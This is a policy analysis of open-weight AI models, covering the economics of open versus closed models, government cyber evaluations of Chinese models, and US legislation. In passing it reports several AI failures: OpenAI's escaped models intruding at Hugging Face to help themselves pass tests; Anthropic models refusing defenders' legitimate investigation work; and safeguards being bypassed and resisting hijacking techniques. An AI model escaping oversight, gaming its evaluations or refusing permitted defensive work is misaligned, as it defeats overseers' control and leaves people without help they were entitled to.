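Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) used the software research to promote open AI. It repeated the claim that companies would have to spend 3.5 times more without open-source software, and said that open models would save even more as adoption grew. The 3.5 figure comes from adding the $8.8 trillion to the roughly $3.4 trillion the world spent on software in 2020, then dividing the total by that spending. It holds only if every company would write its own replacement for the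 open-source software it uses.

Meta commissioned the study it was citing, as the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* discloses. The study also reported that about 63% of companies were using open models, but not how much they used them. In August 2026, an executive at the consulting firm PwC said he did not yet see clients using open models at scale, according to *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026).

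The academic estimates have looser ties to industry. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, though his paper with Yue lists no corporate funder. Two of Demirer's co-authors worked for Microsoft and a third for Amazon. Both companies sell access to open and closed models.

### One company's yearly bill

Suppose a company uses AI to answer customers' questions and sort documents, processing 40 billion tokens of input and 5 billion of output a year. AT&T processes that many tokens in a day, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

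The company would pay $520,000 for a closed model at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Vaughan-Nichols calculated from Vercel's data that closed tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open ones on average, so a typical hosted open model might cost about $67,000. To run an open model itself, the company could rent two machines with eight A100 chips each, keeping one for busy periods and breakdowns. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts the cost of each machine at about $15,000 a month, so two would cost about $360,000 a year.

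The other figures are assumptions. An engineer costs $250,000 a year. The closed model takes a fifth of an engineer's time, the hosted model takes two-fifths, and running the machines takes one and a half engineers. Testing a new model, rewriting instructions and legal review cost $150,000 for the hosted model and $300,000 for the company's own system, which the company spreads over three years.

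| Yearly cost | Closed model | Hosted open model | Open model the company runs itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or machines | $520,000 | $67,000 | $360,000 |
| Staff | $50,000 | $100,000 | $375,000 |
| Switching | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $570,000 | $217,000 | $835,000 |

The hosted open model cuts the total cost by 62%, although its tokens are 87% cheaper. Running its own system is the company's most expensive option, because it pays for machines and engineers even when they are idle. At ten times the volume, with ten times as many machines and the same staff, that system would cost about $4.1 million, compared with $5.25 million for the closed model and about $820,000 for the hosted one. A company with these costs would run its own model to control its data rather than to save money.

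The savings shrink further if the company needs a very capable model. Kimi K3's first hosts mostly charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 5, a closed alternative, cost $5 and $25, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If both could do the work, the company would pay $195,000 for Kimi's tokens and $325,000 for Claude's. With the same staff and switching costs as before, Kimi would save only $30,000 a year. Closed developers often charge much less for input they have already stored, and that discount could eliminate even those savings.

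### Gains to users and losses to developers

Part of a customer's saving is money that another American company no longer receives. Suppose Anthropic spends $200,000 a year on computing to serve the company in the table. If the company moves to the hosted open model, it saves $353,000 a year, but Anthropic loses $320,000 in profit. If the host breaks even, the country gains $33,000. Most of Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion would also have come out of the revenue of closed developers, the largest of which are American.

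The national gain is larger if lower prices let companies do work they otherwise couldn't afford. Tinder's projected AI bill for the year rose from $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million in July, according to 凤凰网, and the company has started sending some users' requests to open models. Without a cheaper option, it might have cut back on AI features. But when a foreign customer switches from an American closed model to a Chinese open one, the American developer loses revenue and the customer's savings stay abroad.

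A Chinese open model such as Kimi can make American businesses more productive while reducing American AI developers' income. Banning its use would reverse both effects and take business from the American companies that host it.

A release restriction would not affect Kimi's users. It would mainly hurt American open-weight developers and customers who want an American model, such as a defence contractor that cannot use a Chinese one. Closed developers would gain less than they would from a ban on Kimi, because Chinese models would still compete with them on price.

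Publishing weights may not be profitable for developers in the short run. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to model how developers decide how open to make their models. It estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be publishing mainly for longer-term reasons. A developer that had to stop publishing might save money at first, and its next few financial results would understate its loss.

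Dean Ball's concern that free models discourage investment in new ones also matters to American users. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models depend heavily on spending by closed developers. Some evidence suggests the danger is limited. Closed models still took 86% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that new models rarely draw their users from rival developers.

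### The cost of limiting only the most capable models

Most AI work does not require the most capable models. In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark, when the best model scored above 0.7. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged only 0.32. The chief executive of DevRev, a software company, told Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that open models were almost as accurate as frontier ones when the company tested them on ordinary business tasks. A rule that kept the weights of the next very large American model private would barely affect a translation business.

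An estimate for all open models therefore greatly overstates the cost of a rule that covers only the most capable ones. Suppose American companies spend $1 billion a year on open models, including $100 million on those the rule covers. If every open model disappeared and replacements cost 50% more, the companies would pay an extra $500 million. If only the covered models disappeared and their users paid two-thirds more for a closed model, as in the comparison of Opus 5 with Kimi K3, the extra cost would be $67 million. That cost would be even lower if some users could switch to a slightly weaker open model, or if the rule covered only American releases.

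The cost would grow if the threshold stayed the same. Nagle and Yue found that in the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science questions. A threshold set at today's frontier could soon cover the ordinary models that most businesses use. Other developers would also be unable to build smaller models from the withheld weights, although the original developer could still distil and publish one.

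To measure this smaller cost, economists would need to know who uses the most capable open models, what they pay and what they would use instead. OpenRouter could offer a random group of customers a discount on Kimi K3 and record which models they used less. If they mostly moved from weaker open models, Kimi's users probably have cheap alternatives and would lose little without it. If they moved from expensive closed models, they would lose more. A company that runs Kimi privately could test it on the same tasks as the best model the rule would still allow, then compare errors and total cost.

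Economists would also have to separate the value of a model from the value of its published weights, because a developer that could not publish the weights might still sell access. Kimi K3 allows a small test of the difference, because Moonshot sold access for eleven days before it published the weights. Comparing changes in the model's price and customers after publication with those of similar models would help show what publication added. Most of the first hosts matched Moonshot's price, so the immediate benefit was probably a choice of where to run the model, which is worth very little to a company that cares only about price.

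## How much safety an American limit buys while foreign weights are available

A release restriction can protect people only by keeping a dangerous ability out of reach. If anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model, stopping Nvidia or Meta from publishing one protects no one. The benefit depends on how far ahead of foreign open models the American model would have been, and for how long.

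### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, stresses that this loss of control is permanent.

Closed models are not secure either. According to Fortune (2026), the administration issued its June order against Anthropic after hearing that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. Published weights should therefore be compared with a closed model that has imperfect safeguards its developer can repair.

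### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed making such comparisons by estimating marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. A researcher would start with a specific threat, establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then estimate what open models add. The researcher would also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research at the time was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. American officials took up the idea of marginal risk the same year.

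By this standard, a new Nemotron model that is slightly worse at hacking than Kimi adds almost no risk, even if it could do serious damage. A developer can therefore defend releasing a dangerous model by pointing to one that another developer has already released.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can hide how much the total risk grows over many releases. If each of ten models raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% over the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together the ten raise the harm by 63%. Marginal risk is still the right measure for judging what one country's rule would achieve.

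### The gap in hacking ability

In July, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. To get this estimate, it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed model that each one matched.

One part of the test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest needed only a technical background, while the hardest usually needed more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The other part used cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step without human help. On one range with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far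 as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

The "four to seven months" comes mainly from two kinds of test on one model and is not a statistical margin of error. AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it is based on only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

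Other researchers have reached similar results with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 offensive tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind.

A lead of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the trailing model can complete.

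In the American government's July test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark of building working attacks from known flaws, while the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. AISI said in July that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

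By December, AISI had compared one Mythos model with an open-weight model on three new ranges, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but enough to show that the two are similar in ability. Kimi refused no requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

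Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range, which two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had both completed by then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models will probably match today's best closed ones in 2027.

### American government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found them behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model was cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, but still about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability.

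CAISI calculated that lag with a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's rescaled scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

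DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That may explain why others report shorter lags in general ability. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. The LessWrong post also warns that the gap can be overstated, because some companies that host open models run them badly. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's weights on servers it rented.

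CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber abilities, close to AISI's result. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused when CAISI asked it to build an attack from a known flaw. None of 31 publicly known techniques for hijacking an AI agent worked on it, which is reassuring for businesses that use the model but does not hinder a criminal who runs a copy without its safeguards.

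The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attack-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

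### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and neither institute's published tests give a lag in months for biological risk.

GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. This shows that its safeguards are weaker, but not that it is more capable, because CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct.

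On graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. This is limited evidence that the two models have similar scientific knowledge. If a model's danger came mainly from what it knew, an American restriction would achieve little. Practical help is probably more important, and multiple-choice questions do not measure it. AISI has found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, but it did not report separate results for open and closed models. A study that gave the same laboratory problems to the best open and closed models, with safeguards removed from both, would show how much a restriction could delay access to this help.

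### A simple model of delay

Suppose an American developer wants to publish a model that is more capable than any open model in the world. Misuse of the published weights would cause *h* units of additional harm a month. After *T* months, defences would have improved so much that the model added no more. If a rule stops the release, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after *D* months, then

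harm prevented = *h* × the smaller of *D* and *T*.

If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, *D* is zero and so is the benefit. This calculation is similar to Commey's but simpler, and it applies to misuse instead of a rival's capability.

If *h* is 10 and *T* is 24 months, publication would cause 240 units of harm in total. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows how much harm a rule would prevent under three assumptions.

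| When a foreign equal appears | American rule alone | If American weights would also speed up the next foreign model | If China also withholds models that fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 6 months | 60 | 100 | 240 |
| After 18 months | 180 | 300 | 240 |

With a six-month delay, the American rule alone prevents a quarter of the harm. With eighteen months, it prevents three-quarters.

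#### If American releases speed up foreign ones

If the American weights are published, a Chinese laboratory could study or build on them and finish its next, stronger model sooner. The second column of results assumes that publication brings that model forward by a third of the delay, since a laboratory that is further behind has more to learn. It also assumes that the stronger model would cause another 20 units of harm a month. With a six-month delay, the restriction then prevents two months of that extra harm, or 40 units, on top of the original 60.

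The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. But Chinese developers can distil closed models too, so a rule on publishing weights would prevent only the extra help that the weights provide. That help might be significant for hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building attacks than the best American models. If so, published American weights could give Chinese developers abilities they have struggled to copy from a closed service.

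#### If China agrees to testing

The last column assumes that China also stops its developers from publishing models that fail a safety test, and that the agreement lasts the full 24 months. It leaves out any speed-up. Chinese cooperation adds 180 units of prevented harm when China is six months behind, but only 60 when it is eighteen months behind. An agreement is therefore most valuable when American action alone prevents the least harm. It could stop the release of future models that fail the test, but it cannot help with a model that is already public.

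Cooperation is far from certain. If China had a 50% chance of keeping to the agreement, and an equally capable Chinese model would appear after six months if it didn't, the expected benefit would be 150 units. Every other country with a developer able to build such a model would also have to join, because the delay would end as soon as any developer published one.

Anthropic's Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.ai voluntarily delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the model above, a two-week delay is worth five units, unless the company uses the time to make the release less dangerous.

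#### Which delay is realistic

The delay may well be zero for the open models that American companies publish now. In December, Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule blocking Ergo would have taken a model away from its users without denying criminals anything, unless Ergo was better than Kimi at a particular dangerous task.

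The six-month row describes what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic released the weights of its best model, which neither does now. Meta's planned release of Muse Spark 1.2 would fit that row only if the model were well ahead of the best Chinese one at release. None of the estimates supports a delay of eighteen months today. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the delay by slowing Chinese training, as Amodei hopes. Limits imposed by Beijing on model releases could also lengthen it.

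The restriction delays the model's benefits as well as its harm. If legitimate users would gain 12 units a month from having the weights, a six-month delay deprives them of 72 units of benefit while preventing 60 units of harm. A longer Chinese lag would increase both totals without changing which is greater, so the case for the restriction depends on whether the model would do more harm than good in an average month.

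### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that helps security researchers find and fix a flaw can also help criminals find and exploit it. The signatories of the July 2026 industry letter think broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The intrusion at Hugging Face that month gave them a good example.

Hugging Face's investigators had turned to GLM-5.2 after Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work, which involved showing a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Running GLM-5.2 on their own machines also kept the attack data, and the passwords and keys it mentioned, inside the company, Hugging Face said in a passage quoted by The Stack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets.

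According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI later announced that the intruders were its own escaped models, which had been looking for information to help them pass the company's tests.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote before OpenAI's announcement that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. That claim came from one developer who had used the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

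The case is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, without someone else's safeguards. It is also a good argument against banning the use of Chinese models, since a ban could have left Hugging Face without the tool that worked. But it is weak evidence against restricting the release of American weights, because GLM-5.2 would have been available anyway. And because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, the case provides no evidence of how much criminals gain from published ones.

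Closed developers could meet part of the need. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A registered investigator might get the analysis that Hugging Face was refused, but would still have to send sensitive data to another company and might have to wait for approval during an attack.

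Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on what a model does well. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 roughly matched leading American models at finding security flaws but was behind at exploiting them (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). This is fairly good for defenders, who need to find flaws to fix them but seldom need a working attack. A skilled enough attacker could still take a flaw the model found and write the exploit by hand.

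#### Using the delay to prepare

AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before everyone has the same abilities. The delay model can show how much this benefit depends on defenders actually having that access.

Suppose six months of work with the new model lets defenders halve the monthly harm, from 10 units to 5. If the developer publishes the weights at once, the harm is 60 units in the first six months and 90 in the next eighteen, or 150 in total. If a rule keeps the weights private for six months, until an equivalent foreign model appears, and defenders do the same work through the closed service, the harm is 90 units, all in the last eighteen months, so the rule prevents 60. But if the closed model refuses their requests, as Anthropic's models did at Hugging Face, defenders cannot start until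 the foreign model appears. The harm is then 60 units in the following six months and 60 in the final year, or 120 in total, so the rule prevents only 30. A government that wanted to restrict weights could therefore prevent considerably more harm by making sure that hospitals, software companies and incident investigators could use the closed model for defence.

#### Why biology may be different

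Amodei replied to the letter that attackers may gain more than defenders, particularly in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although many owners will be slow to install it. Protecting people from a new virus requires developing, manufacturing and distributing vaccines or other defences. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that this takes years even when it goes well.

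If he is right, a six-month delay is far too short to prepare for a biological attack. The delay could still be worthwhile because so much harm is possible in each of those months. But nearly all of the danger would return once a foreign developer published the weights of an equally capable model. Lasting protection would need either an agreement covering every capable developer, or defences that work against many diseases and are in place before the weights are released.

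Amodei presents his view of biology as a worry rather than a finding, and wants testing to settle it. Tests can show whether a model would help an attacker, but they are less useful for comparing that help with what defenders gain, because defenders' gains also depend on how quickly factories and health services can act.

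## How American policy has weighed the two aims since 2023

Federal and state officials have several times considered requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights. Through 2025 they decided against it, usually because open models help innovation and nobody had shown that the danger was large enough. In 2026 members of both parties proposed laws that would let the government block a release.

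### The 2023 executive order and the NTIA report

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security for the weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of open and closed models had the same reporting duty, and neither needed approval to release a model.

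Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. *Curbing Code*, an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, treated the rules' focus on computing power as an early sign of how officials would design export controls on AI. In January 2025, Commerce did use the threshold of 10^26 operations to control weights.

Biden postponed a decision on open weights. He acknowledged in his executive order that publishing them could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, but he cited no evidence for either. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back.

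NTIA published that report in July 2024 after receiving more than 300 comments. The agency assessed the risks that open weights added to those of closed models and existing tools. It accepted the economic argument that open weights bring in researchers and small companies that could never train a large model themselves, and the safety argument that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after publication. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect more evidence, set thresholds for action, and restrict weights if a model crossed them.

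The comments contained more argument than measurement. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that open models increase competition between developers and benefit organisations like itself. Both claims are plausible, but neither would help an official estimate how much a particular rule would reduce competition. NTIA had no estimate of how many developers would respond to a restriction by closing their models or moving abroad, or of how much harm the restriction would prevent.

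NTIA in effect put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. That approach is easier to defend if the government actually looks for the danger. President Trump ended the reporting duty when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 supplied some of the evidence NTIA had wanted, although mostly about Chinese models and hacking.

### The January 2025 export rule

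A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department created an export category (4E091) for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because requiring a licence for them would not keep their capabilities from people who could already download a better model.

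The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing model weights outweighed the risks for the time being, because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Its comparison was brief and included no figures. This reasoning implies that the judgment could change if open models caught up.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries whose access to American chips it limited. These objections were mainly about chips. The rule's controls on model weights covered only closed models, so its withdrawal is not evidence that officials had reconsidered the danger of publishing weights.

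### The AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went from tolerating open models to promoting them. It let developers choose between open and closed release and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It also recommended giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models.

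The plan made two economic arguments for open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt American ones as standards, which the plan said gave them "geostrategic value". The administration did not estimate either benefit or explain why American developers, who were already free to publish their models, had fallen behind China.

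The plan's safety measures were in other chapters. CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks, and institutions with federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their customers. Screening protects against dangerous models whether their publishers are American or Chinese. But officials did not connect these measures to open release. For example, they did not set a test result at which the government would stop encouraging publication.

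### What became of the July 2026 options

All four measures that Axios reported in July 2026 targeted the use of Chinese models. After the industry protested, the administration backed away from a ban. Reuters later reported that the administration was weighing a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI. Under such a rule, Anysphere could keep building on Kimi, but its customers would learn that it does so.

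A disclosure rule would be much less burdensome than a ban, and would address one of the House committees' complaints, that companies can hide a Chinese model's origin by renaming it. It would do little about distillation, the offence that started the dispute. The administration published no comparison of the two measures, so its retreat shows only that the industry's warnings were politically effective.

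Congress took a similar approach to information. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026), a bill that moved forward in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Customers could still choose a Chinese model. The bill would help most if they choose Chinese models because they don't know the risks, and much less if they choose them for their price.

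Meanwhile, the government tightened its supervision of American frontier models. Its August framework was voluntary, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argued in December that a law requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The paper also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The framework promises no limits after release, but that does little for open-weight developers if officials can discourage the release itself.

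### The state laws

California came closest to restricting open weights. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. They would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to assess that risk before release and could have been sued if they misjudged it.

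The bill also divided responsibility for modified versions. If another company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new model and that company became responsible for it. Below those limits, the original developer still had to take reasonable care. Removing safeguards usually costs a tiny fraction of $10 million, so Meta would have had to consider the danger of others doing so before publishing a covered Llama model. However, the final version required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

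Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with its supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also warned that the bill could hold back innovation, though he did not estimate by how much. Open weights were not his main concern. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, including independent checks on developers' claims.

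SB 53, which he signed three months later, follows much of that advice. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Measure | Takes effect | Main duties | Effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Has to consider cheap modifications before publishing |
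| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | Can publish once it has reported |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Can publish, but has less time to investigate an incident |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports, and independent audits from 2028 | Can publish, but pays for a yearly audit |

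None of the three enacted laws in the table requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. California's law counts giving others a model to modify or copy as deployment, so a developer must publish a report on the model before posting its weights. The developer's safety framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but the law doesn't stop the developer from releasing them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses frontier-scale computing power itself. This protects small companies that build on open models, but if one of them removes a model's safeguards, nobody has to report on the modified version.

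The laws set the same rules for open and closed developers but affect them differently. OpenAI can search its own records when someone misuses its model, while Nvidia may learn about an attack that used a downloaded copy of Nemotron from the news, if at all. A duty to report incidents therefore burdens an open-weight developer less and gives the government less information. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and its fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), matter mainly for incidents that a developer can detect.

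The audits in Illinois might be more useful. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state requires them. An auditor can check how a company decided its weights were safe to publish, but an annual audit could easily come after the release.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already drawn strong opposition (Roll Call, 2026). In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other House members proposed letting the government order dangerous models shut down or restricted (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such an order would not stop copies of a published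 model.

The table compares five later proposals.

| Proposal | What a developer must do before release | Government power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Publish a report on the model | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides similar laws |
| Senate draft, September | Design the model to prevent catastrophic risks | Can block unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Overrides them |
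| MONITOR Act, December | Get approval | Can refuse approval | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Pass government tests and meet federal standards | Can block unacceptably dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, December | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal standards | Can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws alone |

#### Whether publication would need permission

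Only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing system. Under it, Nvidia could not publish a covered model until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December bills, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Requiring a developer to pass tests and letting the Commerce Secretary block a release would have a similar effect on publication to requiring a licence.

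The July version of the FRONTIER Act was much milder. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer could publish a model after reporting on its abilities, restrictions and risks. The Commerce Secretary could intervene only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Together the two orders could delay a release by 135 days, slightly more than AISI's lower estimate of the gap between open and closed models in cyber abilities.

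The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not have used export law on those grounds, so companies would have had more warning of what to expect than Anthropic had in June.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is especially important for open weights because, for biological and cyber weapons, it counted only help that was "not otherwise publicly available". If Kimi K3.1 Pro already offers that help to anyone who downloads it, an equally capable American model would probably fall outside this part of the definition. This is consistent with the logic of marginal risk, and would spare American developers from restrictions that prevent no harm. But each Chinese release would also raise the level of danger a model must pose before the American government could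 act.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care and a federal power to block releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The article summarises a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. The bill would cover the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. If that limit stayed in the bill, most American open-weight models would be exempt until they reached the frontier.

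Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which partly addresses what should happen to an open model that fails a mandatory test, something Amodei had not explained in July. *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the government could block a launch if the model posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic, the company that opponents most often accuse of wanting to ban open weights, was therefore proposing less government power than some legislators were.

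#### Who would answer for modified versions

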